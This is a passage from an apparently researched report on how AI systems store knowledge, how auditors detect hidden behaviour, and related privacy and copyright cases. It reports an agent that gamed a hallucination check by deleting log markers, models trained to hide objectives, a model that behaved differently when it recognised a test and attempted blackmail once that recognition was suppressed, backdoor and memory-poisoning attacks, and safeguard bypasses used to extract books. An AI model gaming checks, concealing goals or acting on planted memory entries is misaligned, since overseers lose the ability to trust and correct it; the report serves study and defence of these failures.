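An adapter can make the removable unit as small as one person. LoRA, the most common kind, leaves a weight matrix *W* unchanged and adds the product of two much smaller ones:

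W′ = W + BA

If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 8, *B* and *A* together contain 65,536, or 0.4% as many, so it is practical for an operator to store a separate adapter for each user, as a 2024 method called One PEFT Per User does.

Deleting the adapter removes everything it learned about the user, provided that the main model was never trained on that person's data. To remove only one fact, such as an old address, the operator has to delete it from the user's stored records and train a new adapter on the rest. This takes little compute compared with retraining the main model, but it is possible only if the operator has kept those records.

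Adapters can also interfere with one another. Roland and colleagues trained a LoRA adapter for each of their four subjects on a frozen model that had not been trained on any of them. Adapters used alone worked about as well as GRAM modules, but performance generally fell when several were active at once. An operator who wants to combine a user's adapter with one for the user's employer would have to test the combination.

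### Memory tables inside the network

Some networks contain a large table of entries and use only a few of them for each token. In a memory layer, every entry has a key and a value, both lists of numbers that training sets. The layer turns the hidden state into a query *q*, finds the keys *kᵢ* that match it best, and adds up their values *vᵢ*:

output = Σ aᵢ · vᵢ, where the weights *aᵢ* are larger for closer matches between *q* and *kᵢ*

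This resembles a search in an external store, but it doesn't return readable text. According to Feldman and colleagues, such memories are "not directly inspectable or editable". An operator can set a single entry to zero, but a fact may be spread over several entries, and each entry may help store many facts.

Changes to a table can still be fairly local. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) taught a model new facts by training only the entries the model used more for those facts than for ordinary text. The model's score on an older set of questions fell by 11%, compared with 89% when all the weights were trained. This is promising for adding facts, but it doesn't show that an operator could remove one.

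Engram, which DeepSeek published in 2026, makes the relevant entries easier to find. It uses a fixed formula, called a hash function, to convert the last few tokens of the text into row numbers in a table, so an operator can calculate which rows the words "Napoleon Bonaparte" use. But those rows hold only numbers, and other phrases share them, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10 billion possible pairs, far more than the table has rows. Clearing Napoleon's rows would damage whatever else depends on them, and the rest of the network may still store his birthday.

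Pouransari and colleagues divide a model's memory by topic in *Pretraining with Hierarchical Memories*. Their method sorts training documents into broad groups and then into narrower ones, and gives each group its own block of weights. In one version, a model with 160 million weights fetches 18 million more from a bank of 4.6 billion, based on the text it is processing. An operator could delete the block for a topic, much like a GRAM module, but couldn't delete a single fact within it, such as a birthday. Broader blocks and the main model also learn from the same documents, so deleting a narrow block wouldn't guarantee that its facts were gone.

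### Compressing a store into weights

Operators may want to move knowledge in the opposite direction, from a store into weights, because searching takes time. In *MLP Memory*, Wei, Cao and colleagues (2025) started from kNN-LM, the early design that mixes a datastore's predictions with the model's own. They trained a separate network to imitate the datastore search, then used it in place of the datastore in kNN-LM's formula, where λ now sets the weight of the network's prediction.

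A kNN-LM datastore for 5 billion tokens takes up 40 terabytes, or about 8 kilobytes per token, mostly to store the list of numbers that represents each token's context. The memory network, with 1 billion weights, takes up 4 gigabytes, or less than one byte per token. It produced its first token 2.5 times as fast as a RAG system and 5.6 times as fast as kNN-LM, and its speed doesn't depend on how much text went into it. On five sets of questions, it raised the accuracy of a model with 7 billion weights by an average of 12.3% relative to the model alone.

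The operator gains this speed but loses control over individual entries. In the datastore, each entry belongs to one position in one document, so the operator can delete everything that came from that document. The memory network has less than a byte per token, so it can't contain a separate record for each entry, and deleting a document from the original datastore doesn't change the trained network. To remove the document properly, the operator would have to recompute the search results without it and train the network again. Wei and colleagues' training run took about as much computation as one pass through the data with a 7-billion-weight model.

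An operator can still easily detach the whole memory network by setting λ to zero, which restores the original model, including whatever it already knew. The operator could also keep the datastore as a master copy and retrain the memory network at intervals, but a deleted document would keep influencing answers until the next retraining.

### Memory written as code

Agents can also save know-how as programs. *Voyager* (2023) describes an agent that played Minecraft by having GPT-4 write short programs. When a program worked, the software saved it in a skill library with a description and an embedding so the agent could find it later. More complex skills could call simpler ones. The agent's abilities grew while GPT-4's weights stayed the same.

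The *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) changes an agent's own code. A language model proposes a change to the program that runs the agent, the software tests the new version on programming problems, and an archive stores it with a record of the version it came from. On SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, these changes raised the agent's success rate from 20% to 50%. The language model's weights again stayed the same, so the whole improvement was in code that people could read.

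Programmers manage such code with version control systems like Git, which record each change, its date and the account that made it. A line-by-line comparison shows what a version added or removed. If a fault appears somewhere in 1,000 successive versions, the operator can test the middle one, discard the half that can't contain the first faulty version, and repeat. This takes about ten tests, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. The operator can then restore the last good version.

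An operator can also save old copies of a network's weights, and restoring one works as well as restoring old code. But comparing two copies gives millions or billions of small differences, which nobody can read as a list of new facts. With code, the operator can often undo one change and keep the later ones.

The *Darwin Gödel Machine* experiments include a case where this record was useful. The researchers had asked the agent to reduce its false claims about having used tools. One version got a perfect score by removing the log markers that the checking program relied on. The researchers could trace the change to particular lines, but someone still had to look for it, and an agent that rewrites itself quickly may produce more code than people can review.

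### Why deleting a line differs from deleting a record

Suppose an agent has written a routine that converts French revolutionary dates, and a second routine uses it to calculate Napoleon's age at the coup of 18 Brumaire, Year VIII (9 November 1799). If the operator deletes the first routine, the second stops working, whereas deleting Napoleon's birthday from a database leaves the other rows unchanged.

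Correcting code can cause less obvious problems. If the conversion routine gave every date one day late, another routine may have subtracted a day to compensate. After the operator fixes the error, that second routine will give dates one day early, with no error message. Programming tools can list the places where one routine calls another by name, and automated tests can compare results before and after a change. Both methods can miss problems when an agent picks skills by searching their descriptions, because it may combine them in ways nobody has tested.

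Version history makes changes easy to undo, but it also preserves data that an operator wants to delete. If an agent writes a user's address into a program, removing that line from the current version leaves the address in earlier versions. To remove it completely, the operator has to rewrite the history and delete any copies made from it. In a branching archive like the one in the *Darwin Gödel Machine*, each later version may have inherited the line.

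Deleting a skill also doesn't delete the ability behind it. A language model that wrote a date converter can probably write it again, because its weights contain knowledge of programming and the calendar. The deletion is more lasting if the program contains something the model can't reproduce, such as a measurement or a private address.

### How the designs compare

The designs differ most in the smallest unit that an operator can remove and in the evidence that the removal is complete.

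| Design | Detachable? | Readable? | Smallest practical unit of removal | Evidence of complete removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGTM | Yes | No | A subject chosen before training | Relearning as slow as after strict filtering, in a small model |
| GRAM | Yes | No | A subject chosen before training | Similar to filtering after mild retraining, but the main network also learns from the subject |
| MemSinks | Yes | No | All memorized passages together | Incomplete: at least half of the memorization gap closed |
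| FlexOlmo | Yes | No | One owner's whole contribution | Follows from the design if data sets don't overlap and the router has no extra tuning |
| Adapter for one user | Yes | No | Everything learned about that user | Follows from the design if the main model never saw the user's data |
| Memory layers and Engram | Single entries, with side effects | No | An entry, which many facts may share | No guarantee from the design |
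| Hierarchical memories | Yes, in blocks | No | A topic | No guarantee from the design |
| MLP Memory | Yes | No | The whole memory network | Follows from the design for the memory network, but the main model may know the same facts |
| Skill library | Yes | Yes | A line, if nothing depends on it | Operators can search the code, its history and known copies |
| Agent's own program | Only in parts | Yes | A line, if nothing depends on it | The same, but later versions may have inherited the line |

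## Tests of who can read and who can alter each kind of memory

Nobody can read a network's weights as text, but an auditor can question the model, examine its internal activity or search the text it learned from. Researchers have tested how well these methods work by hiding something in a model and having others look for it.

### Auditing models with hidden behavior

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to exploit the supposed biases of reward models, the programs developers often use to score a model's answers during training. These included a preference for recipes with chocolate. They then had four teams investigate the model without telling them the objective. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three of the four teams found it. The team that failed could only send the model questions, while the others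 also had its weights and training data.

Four teams are too few to show which kind of access mattered most, and the same people can't repeat the exercise once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore gave the auditor's job to an AI agent. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3, a Meta model with 70 billion weights, and trained each to have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half learned the behavior from example conversations and half from documents describing it, and all were also trained not to admit it. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. An audit succeeded if one of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

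With ordinary chat, 35.5% of the audits succeeded. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used another model to write many different openings for the audited model to continue, and didn't look inside the network. Tools that examined or altered internal activity helped less. One of them, meant to make the audited model more honest, lowered the success rate to 22.3%, partly because the model's answers often included confessions to faults it didn't have.

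The success rate also depended on how a model had learned its behavior. Averaged over all tools, it was 51.3% for the easiest group and 22.2% for the hardest, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confessing. In the hardest group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. An auditor who finds nothing in a real model can't tell which group the model resembles.

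Sometimes the agent had evidence of a behavior and still missed it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the given test cases. A tool detected internal activity related to programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding. A more capable agent would probably have followed up on this evidence. But Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their models may be easier to audit than models that develop faults without being deliberately trained to have them.

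### Reading internal activity

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, presents a tool called the Jacobian lens. It lists the words that a hidden state makes the model more likely to produce, either immediately or later in the text. For each layer, the researchers calculate a matrix

J = E[∂h_final / ∂h]

Here *h* is a hidden state at that layer, *h*_final is the last layer's state for the same token or a later one, and *E* is the average over many tokens in 1,000 prompts. *J* thus describes how a small change at one layer typically affects the model's output. To read a particular hidden state, the software calculates

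scores = softmax(W · norm(J · h))

where *W* is the matrix that the model itself uses to turn its final state into a score for each token. The function norm rescales the state, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. The tokens with the highest scores form a list that a person can read.

The researchers tried the lens on the model from the 2025 exercise. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared among the 25 highest-ranked tokens at the start of its answers, even when the question was unrelated to its objective. They never appeared in a comparison model without that objective. But the researchers already knew what the model was hiding and looked for those two words. An auditor without that knowledge would have to pick them out of a list of mostly words like "assistant" and "chat".

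The lens also shows only what is active at the moment it is applied. In a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks, words such as "secretly" and "fraud" ranked high at the start of answers to ordinary coding requests, but the lens showed no such signal on other subjects.

A model's internal activity can help explain why it passed a test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never attempted blackmail in 180 runs of a staged scenario, but words such as "fake" and "fictional" ranked high in its internal activity as it read the prompt. When researchers removed the corresponding patterns from its hidden states, it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. An auditor who relied on the model's ordinary answers would have missed this tendency.

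### Why an audit of weights seldom proves absence

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a shorter account of the same research, reports that the lens reads less than a tenth of the model's total activity. The model can recall simple facts without that part, so it could give Napoleon's birthday even if the date never appeared in the lens. The full paper doesn't claim that monitoring this activity is enough. Well-practised behavior may bypass it, and the lens has trouble with concepts that have no single-token name.

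An audit also depends on trying an input that brings out the hidden knowledge or behavior. This is especially hard with a backdoor whose trigger the auditor doesn't know. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) measured how often models with planted backdoors produced the attacker's chosen output on similar prompts without the trigger. After the later stages of training, they did so in at most 0.06% of samples, and models with one type of backdoor never did. If the rate is *p*, the probability of seeing the output at least once in *n* samples is

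1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

To have a 95% chance of seeing an output that appears in 0.06% of samples, an auditor would need about 5,000 samples, and would then have to recognize it. If the rate were zero, sampling would never reveal it.

### Tracing answers to training text

If the training text is available, an auditor can search it for the source of an answer. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this for OLMo, a family of models whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes their training data. The largest model's training data contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens.

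The tool relies on an index that lists every position in this text in the alphabetical order of the words that follow it. The software finds a phrase by repeatedly halving the list, as programmers do when they look for the first faulty version of their code. This takes about 42 comparisons, because 2⁴² is about 4.4 trillion. Tracing an answer involves four main steps:

1. The software finds the longest phrases in the answer that also appear word for word in the training text.
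2. It keeps the most distinctive ones, up to about 5% of the number of tokens in the answer.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each phrase.
4. It ranks the documents by how well they match the question and the answer as a whole.

The first three steps took an average of 4.5 seconds for answers of about 458 tokens. A language model rated the relevance of the top document at an average of 1.82 on a scale from 0 to 3.

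Liu and colleagues warn against treating these documents as the cause of an answer or as evidence that the answer is true. The tool finds only exact matches, and the model may have learned a fact from a document that words it differently. Other methods estimate a document's actual influence on the model, but they need too much computation to use on trillions of tokens.

*Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) shows that exact matching can easily fail when someone renames the variables in a piece of code, because each new name interrupts the match. OLMoTrace, which uses exact matching, did better than a competing tool on snippets of 7 tokens. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, it was 30 to 45 percentage points behind on a score for how high the true source ranks in the results.

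Matches may also explain little about a model's decisions. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used OLMoTrace on moral judgments by an OLMo model. Of the matching text, 86% was in the model's reasoning, 12% in its explanation and only about 1% in its decision. A small share is expected because decisions are usually short, but an auditor would still learn little about where the decision came from.

### What an auditor can learn from a store

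An auditor of a text store can list its entries, search them for a name and compare two versions to see what changed. A complete list lets the auditor confirm that the store has no entry for Napoleon, although other entries may still imply his birthday. No test of weights can confirm with comparable certainty that a memory is absent.

A retrieval log records which passages the software put in the model's context for each answer. It doesn't prove that the answer came from them, since the weights may hold the same fact. The auditor can check by changing the fact in the passage and asking again.

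Crespin and colleagues' experiment with swapped facts was a test of this kind. In more than a fifth of cases involving the most popular entities, a log would have listed a source that the model didn't follow.

*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on whether an agent's saved notes affect its answers. A user made a claim in one session, and the researchers tested the agent in another. The notes sometimes stated the claim more confidently than the user had, which would have misled a reader about what the user had said. When the researchers edited those notes, the agent relied on the claim less.

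Even an accurate log of the text may be incomplete. Lin and colleagues cite a study in which a model sometimes made different decisions depending on whether the software reused a saved key-value cache or recomputed it from the same visible text. The saved cache carried information from the context in which the software created it, which an auditor who has only the text would miss.

### The cost of a readable store

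A store that auditors can inspect can also expose its contents to people who shouldn't see them. In 2023, Yangsibo Huang and colleagues found that kNN-LM, the early design with a datastore of training examples, was more likely to leak private information from its datastore than an ordinary model was from its weights. In the same year, John Morris and colleagues recovered 92% of 32-token passages word for word from their embeddings. A store may therefore not be private even if it contains only embeddings, which people can't read directly.

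More recent research has looked at agents' memories. Lin and colleagues describe an attack that uses an agent's replies to estimate what private records the agent holds, then adapts its next questions. An attempt counts as successful if it recovers at least one new record, so a high success rate doesn't mean that most of the store has leaked. Another attack tests whether a known record is in the memory. This can be harmful even if it reveals no new text, for example when the record concerns a person's illness.

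Some leaks occur without an attacker. In one experiment with simulated users, the software searched everyone's memories together and sometimes returned one user's entries to another. Separate stores, a filter on the owner's name or a check before the text reached the model could each prevent this. Lin and colleagues state the general rule as

R(q, π, M) ⊆ {m ∈ M : π ∈ scope(m)}

When a person queries a separate memory store, the search must return only entries that person has permission to see. Ordinary weights have no equivalent restriction, because the same weights process every user's question. Modules such as those in GRAM can restrict access to whole subjects, but not to a single fact such as one person's address.

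Tools for auditing weights can create a similar problem. Liu and colleagues note that OLMoTrace could make it easier to find private or copyrighted material in the training text.

### Poisoned training text

An attacker can alter what a model learns without access to its weights. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) considered an attacker who can change some of the training documents, for instance because the developer collects them from the public web. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch on data that included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which were meant to create a backdoor that made the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase.

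The attack worked on models of every size tested with 250 poisoned documents, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those documents made up only 0.00016% of the training tokens for the model with 13 billion weights. The attack failed with 100 documents. The backdoored models wrote normally without the trigger, so a standard evaluation could easily miss the backdoor.

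In a separate experiment, Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that switched the model's language from English to German. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the poisoned examples into the training data. An operator can't count on further training alone to remove a backdoor, especially without knowing how to test for it.

Attacks that make a model produce gibberish are easy to measure, but more useful attacks may be less reliable. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* tracked planted behaviors through several stages of training. In one set of results for models with 4 billion weights, the attack worked 1.1% of the time after pretraining, 16.2% after fine-tuning on examples and 12.5% after the final stage. The final rate ranged from 1.9% to 22.4% across three training runs. Later training can therefore make a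 backdoor more effective.

These experiments planted behaviors rather than false facts. Nothing else in the training text conflicts with a made-up trigger, whereas many documents would contradict a false birth date for Napoleon. Changing a well-known fact would therefore probably take more than 250 documents, though an obscure fact might take fewer than a well-known one.

### Damage through deletion requests

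Unlearning gives outsiders another way to alter a model. *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that removing one person, company or other entity can damage what the model knows about another, even if the two seem unrelated. This happens when the model's internal representations of the two overlap, much as editing a fact about Napoleon can affect facts about Joseph if their keys overlap.

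An attacker could exploit this by asking the operator to remove entities that overlap with the real target. Each request would be legitimate, and none would have to name the target. The attack worked even when the attacker could only question the model and submit requests. The removal would pass the operator's usual check, which covers only the entities in the request.

Li and colleagues propose estimating beforehand which protected entities a request puts at risk, then restoring any that are damaged. The method repaired most of the damage while keeping the requested entities suppressed. But the operator has to list the protected entities in advance and may leave out the one an attacker has chosen.

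### Removing a backdoor from the weights

Once an operator knows the trigger, a small change to the weights may be enough to stop a backdoor. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, compare a model's hidden states with and without the trigger to find a direction *b* that represents the backdoor. Simply removing this direction made the model more likely to comply with harmful requests, because it overlaps with the directions involved in refusing them. Their method, NEEDLE, therefore changes a weight matrix *W* to

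W′ = W − u(bᵀW) / ‖u‖², where u = b − R(Rᵀb)

The columns of *R* are four directions that represent refusal, and *u* is the part of *b* that doesn't overlap with them. After the change, bᵀW′ = 0, so the matrix no longer adds anything along the backdoor direction. RᵀW′ equals RᵀW, so the matrix's contribution to refusal stays the same. NEEDLE repeats this layer by layer and corrects small shifts caused by changing earlier layers.

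NEEDLE had the lowest average attack success rate of the defences that Kim and colleagues compared. The rate was zero for attacks that make a model insert malicious code. NEEDLE works without a clean copy of the model or the poisoned training data, and it changed the model's ordinary answers less than the other defences did.

The main difficulty is that the operator has to know the trigger, which an audit may fail to find. Other methods can work without the trigger, but Kim and colleagues note that the success of these methods varies between models and attacks. Even after the backdoor stops working, the weights may still hold some of what the model learned from the poisoned data, just as a model that fails to answer a question may still hold the fact.

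### Poisoned stores

Attackers can poison a store without waiting for anyone to train a new model. Lin and colleagues group attacks on agents' memories by the access they require:

| Access the attacker needs | Reported result |
|---|---|
| Permission to write to the store | At least 80% success with less than 0.1% of the store poisoned |
| One conversation with the agent | 35.6% success on one memory system |
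| Ordinary questions to the agent | The agent saved malicious records itself |
| Control of a web page that the agent visits | The page influenced the agent's memory without any direct contact |

Lin and colleagues warn that the success rates aren't comparable, because each study defines success differently. The attack that needed one conversation succeeded 76.6% of the time when the software retrieved the poisoned entry, but 35.6% of the time overall, which implies that the software retrieved the entry in slightly less than half of the attempts.

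Memory poisoning can be hard to notice because an agent may save the poisoned entry in one session and use it weeks later in another, so someone who checks only one of these sessions sees only part of the attack. Filters that look for suspicious content can also miss a plain false statement, such as a web page's claim that Napoleon was born in 1796 instead of 1769, because nothing in the sentence looks malicious.

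An operator can instead give less weight to entries from untrusted sources. In one study, this restored some of the lost accuracy but could also exclude correct information from those sources.

### Restoring a store

If the operator has kept snapshots, the simplest repair is to go back to one from before the attack. But users may have deleted other entries since then, and the old snapshot still contains them. Lin and colleagues therefore require that

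L(rollback(Mₜ, t₀)) = Pₜ(L(M_t₀))

Here *M_t₀* is the store at the earlier time *t₀*, and *L* selects the entries the agent can use. *Pₜ* applies the deletions and access restrictions in force at the present time *t*. For example, a rollback may bring back Napoleon's correct birthday, but not an address the user deleted last week.

Restoring a snapshot also loses legitimate entries saved after the attack. To keep them, the operator has to remove only the poisoned entries and anything derived from them. In one study of agents that learned new skills from earlier ones, removing the harmful skills recovered little of the lost performance. Removing all the skills derived from them as well recovered more, but not all of it, even though the researchers knew exactly which skills those were.

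Deleting a source can erase more of the store when each summary covers more text. LinEra records every source that the software could see when it wrote a summary, and deleting a source makes all the summaries based on it unreadable. In a test on ten conversations, deleting 1% of the turns erased 73.0% of the derived memories when each summary covered a whole session, but only 3.8% when each covered four turns. The score on questions about the conversations fell from 27.8 to 13.8 with session summaries, and from 31.8 to 30.7 with four-turn summaries. Rewriting the erased summaries from the remaining turns could presumably reverse some of this drop.

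Like rerunning a session, restoring a store can't undo what the agent has already done.

### Whether stores are easier to alter and to repair

The tests mostly suggest that a separate store is easier to alter than a model's weights. A single conversation or web page can be enough to plant a false entry in a store, and that entry can affect an answer as soon as the software retrieves it. A poisoned document can alter the weights only if it gets into a developer's training text and stays there until someone trains a model on it. But an attacker may not need special access in either case. A poisoned model can also affect all its users, whereas a poisoned private store usually affects only its owner.

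Stores are also easier to repair than weights if the operator has snapshots and a record of where each entry came from. Without them, someone has to find the false entries by reading, which may be impractical in a large store. An operator can also save and restore old copies of weights, which works well if the attack happened during a late stage such as fine-tuning. But if the poison was spread throughout pretraining, the only clean copies may be too early to be useful. Retraining helps only after someone has found the poisoned documents.

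The experiments used different attacks on different systems, so we can't tell from them how large either advantage is. Much of a store's advantage in repair depends on how the operator maintains it, and it helps only after someone notices the problem. If a user reports that an assistant gives 1796 as Napoleon's birth year, the operator of a store can search for that date and check who added it. The developer of a model can search its training text in the same way, but the documents that contain the date may not be the ones the model learned it from.

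## What deployed products and legal cases show

Researchers can open a store or retrain a model to see what is left after a deletion. Users of a commercial assistant can do neither, so they rely mostly on the provider's terms. Outsiders have tested some of providers' claims about their models, and lawsuits have made companies explain in court what their models and logs contain.

### What providers promise to delete

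In terms published in 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had different rules for a user's chats, the notes saved from them and the models trained on them. When a user deleted a chat, OpenAI removed it from the account immediately and said it would erase it from its systems within 30 days, unless it had already separated the chat from the user's identity or had to keep it for legal or security reasons. Deleting a chat didn't delete the memories ChatGPT had saved from it. OpenAI could keep a log of a saved memory for up to 30 days after the user deleted it.

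Anthropic also allowed itself 30 days to erase a deleted chat. It kept other chats for up to five years if the user let it train models on them. If the user later withdrew that permission, Anthropic left the chats out of future training runs, but they remained in runs that had already started and in finished models.

Google kept a record of chats with its assistant, Gemini, for 18 months by default, and users could delete it sooner. If human reviewers had read a chat, Google stored a copy separately from the user's account and kept it for up to three years, even if the user deleted the original.

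None of these terms included a promise to remove a deleted chat from a model that had already been trained on it. Under OpenAI's privacy policy, people could ask the company to correct a false statement about them, but it might not be able to do so for technical reasons. They could then ask OpenAI to keep their personal information out of ChatGPT's answers, which would suppress the information without removing it from the model.

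In April 2024, the Austrian privacy group noyb complained to the country's data protection authority on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it couldn't correct the date. It could block answers about the person, but this would also have blocked accurate information. Correcting the date in a database wouldn't have blocked anything else.

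### An order to keep deleted chats

A court can stop an operator from deleting chat logs. The New York Times is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and argued that deleted chats might contain evidence of ChatGPT reproducing its articles. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang in New York ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs it would otherwise have deleted, including those users had asked it to delete.

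The order affected ordinary ChatGPT accounts, free and paid, but not business customers with a zero-retention agreement, because OpenAI didn't store their text. OpenAI's duty to keep new chats ended on 26 September 2025, but the company still had to keep what it had already set aside. In November, Wang also ordered OpenAI to give the publishers a sample of 20 million chats with identifying details removed.

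A person who deleted a chat in June 2025 could no longer see it, but OpenAI could still recover it. OpenAI had nothing to recover for customers with zero-retention agreements. A court could presumably order a company to keep an old copy of a model's weights too, but lawyers couldn't search the weights by user and date as they can search a log.

### Companies that write to assistants' memories

In February 2026, Microsoft's security researchers reported that companies were trying to plant advertising in the memories of AI assistants. Typically, a company puts a "Summarize with AI" button on its website that opens the visitor's own assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt asks for a summary of the page and tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant saves this instruction, it may favor the company in later conversations about other topics.

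Over 60 days, the researchers found more than 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies in 14 industries. These figures count attempts, so they don't show how often an assistant saved the instruction or acted on it. Microsoft also reported that it had added protections to its Copilot assistant and that some of the earlier examples no longer worked.

The visitor's click let these companies write to the store without breaking into anything. The laboratory attacks on agents' memories worked in much the same way, but these were ordinary businesses using the technique for marketing. The user can find and delete the entry, but only after suspecting that it is there.

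### Books recovered from the weights

Developers often tell courts that their models don't store the works they learned from. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) tested this claim on models whose weights anyone can download. The researchers gave each model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. For 42% of the first Harry Potter novel, Llama 3.1 70B had at least a 50% chance of doing so. That requires an average probability of about 98.6% for each correct token (0.986⁵⁰ ≈ 0.5), which rules out coincidence.

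The researchers also reconstructed a heavily memorized book by giving a model one opening passage and letting it continue from its own output. For some books, the Llama 3 models had memorized about ten times the researchers' initial worst-case estimate.

Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They measured how much of a book they could recover in long, nearly word-for-word stretches. For the first Harry Potter novel, their best results were:

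| Model | Share of the book recovered | Did they have to get round safeguards? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes |

The settings differed between models, so the figures can't be used to rank them. The figures also don't represent books in general, because Ahmed and colleagues chose mostly books that Llama 3.1 had memorized heavily. Most of their tests on eleven books still in copyright recovered 10% or less. All four developers have since released newer models, which may behave differently.

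Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused to recite the novel when asked directly, but produced nearly all of it after the researchers bypassed its safeguards. The refusal had suppressed text that was still in the weights. The low figure for GPT-4.1 is harder to interpret because the model stopped complying after the first chapter. It may have memorized little of the book, or much more than the researchers extracted.

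### Song lyrics in Munich

In November 2025, courts in Munich and London ruled a week apart on whether an AI model contains copies of the works it was trained on. In the Munich case, GEMA, which manages the rights of songwriters and composers in Germany, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine popular German songs, including Kristina Bach's "Atemlos". GEMA argued that GPT-4 and GPT-4o had memorized the lyrics and that ChatGPT reproduced them when users asked for them.

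OpenAI replied that its models store statistical patterns, not texts. BananaIP's *When Chatbots Sing Songs AI Outputs and Copyright Liability* reports that OpenAI also argued that a model only calculates probabilities, and that separate software then chooses the words, partly at random. OpenAI said the users who wrote the prompts were responsible for the results.

The Regional Court of Munich mostly sided with GEMA. According to Mondaq's *The Historic Ruling Of The Regional Court In Munich*, both sides agreed that OpenAI had trained its models on the lyrics. The court relied on research showing that training data can remain in a model's parameters. It also compared the original lyrics with ChatGPT's answers to simple questions such as "What are the lyrics to the song?" The answers contained some invented text, mostly at the beginning or end, but the songs were recognizable. The court considered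 the matching passages too long and complex to be a coincidence.

The court concluded that the lyrics were fixed in the model's parameters, which made the model a reproduction under copyright law. In its view, a work can be fixed as a set of probabilities as long as someone can make it perceptible again. GEMA therefore didn't have to show which weights held which lines. Researchers haven't solved that problem either, since causal tracing is a poor guide to where a model stores an individual fact.

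OpenAI also invoked the EU's exception for text and data mining, which lets people copy works they can lawfully access in order to analyze them automatically, unless the rights holder has opted out. According to Mondaq's *AI Training Meets Copyright Law*, the judges held that the exception covers temporary copies made for analysis but not lasting copies in a finished model. They also held OpenAI responsible for the outputs because it had designed and trained the models.

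The court prohibited further reproduction of the lyrics and awarded damages. If the model is an unlawful copy, filtering the lyrics out of ChatGPT's answers wouldn't be enough to comply, because the copy would still be in the weights. OpenAI would presumably have to license the songs or stop using those models where German law applies. OpenAI has appealed, and Deutschlandfunk's *ChatGPT-Firma geht gegen Urteil zu Nutzung von Liedtexten* (2026) reported in April that the company believes the court misunderstood how its models work.

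### Photographs in London

Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI over Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from written descriptions. Stability didn't deny copying Getty's photographs to train the model. Getty claimed that the training and some of the generated images infringed its copyright, but dropped both claims at the end of the trial.

Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI* explains why Getty dropped its claims about training and generated images. UK copyright law applies only to acts in the UK, and Stability's witnesses gave fairly convincing evidence that all the training took place on servers abroad. Stability's limited records made it hard for Getty to show otherwise. Getty said it dropped the claim about generated images because Stability agreed to block the prompts that produced them, though the article says this was probably not the main reason.

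Getty's remaining claim was secondary infringement, which concerns importing or distributing infringing copies. Getty argued that the weights were a transformed version of its photographs. BananaIP's *Images Copyright and AI Getty Vs. Stable Diffusion* reports Stability's reply that the weights encode statistical relationships from which nobody can reconstruct the original images.

On 4 November 2025, the High Court rejected Getty's copyright claim. According to Mondaq's *U.K. High Court Issues First Major Ruling On Generative AI And IP*, the court held that an infringing copy must at some point have consisted of, contained or stored a copy of the work, and that Stable Diffusion never had. Getty won only a small part of its trademark case, because some early versions of the model had generated images with Getty's watermark.

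On 16 December 2025, the judge gave Getty permission to appeal on the copyright point (Mondaq, *Getty Images v. Stability AI*). The appeal came before the Court of Appeal in late 2026 (Pinsent Masons, *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*).

### Why the two courts disagreed

The Munich and London rulings conflict on the law. The Munich court held that a model contains a work if simple prompts can make it produce the work in recognizable form. The London court held that the model must have contained or stored a copy at some time, and that learning patterns from the work isn't enough.

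Both could be right about the facts, however. The Munich judges had answers from ChatGPT that matched the lyrics, whereas Getty had dropped its claim about the generated images. The models also learned from different material. Lyrics of famous songs appear on many websites, and repetition makes a model more likely to memorize a text. Most of Getty's millions of photographs probably appeared only a few times in the training data, but the watermark appeared on many of them, which may be why the model could reproduce it.

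Experiments on image models fit this explanation. In 2023, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues tried to extract 350,000 of the most frequently repeated images in the training data of an early version of Stable Diffusion, and recovered about 100. Such models can therefore retain recognizable copies of training images, but probably do so for only a very small fraction of them.

### A second ruling from Munich

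On 31 July 2026, the Munich court ruled in another case brought by GEMA, against Suno, whose model generates music. The dispute concerned the music, not the lyrics, of six works, including "Big in Japan" and "Daddy Cool". GEMA had given the model each song's original lyrics, title and style, but no information about its melody, harmony, rhythm or arrangement.

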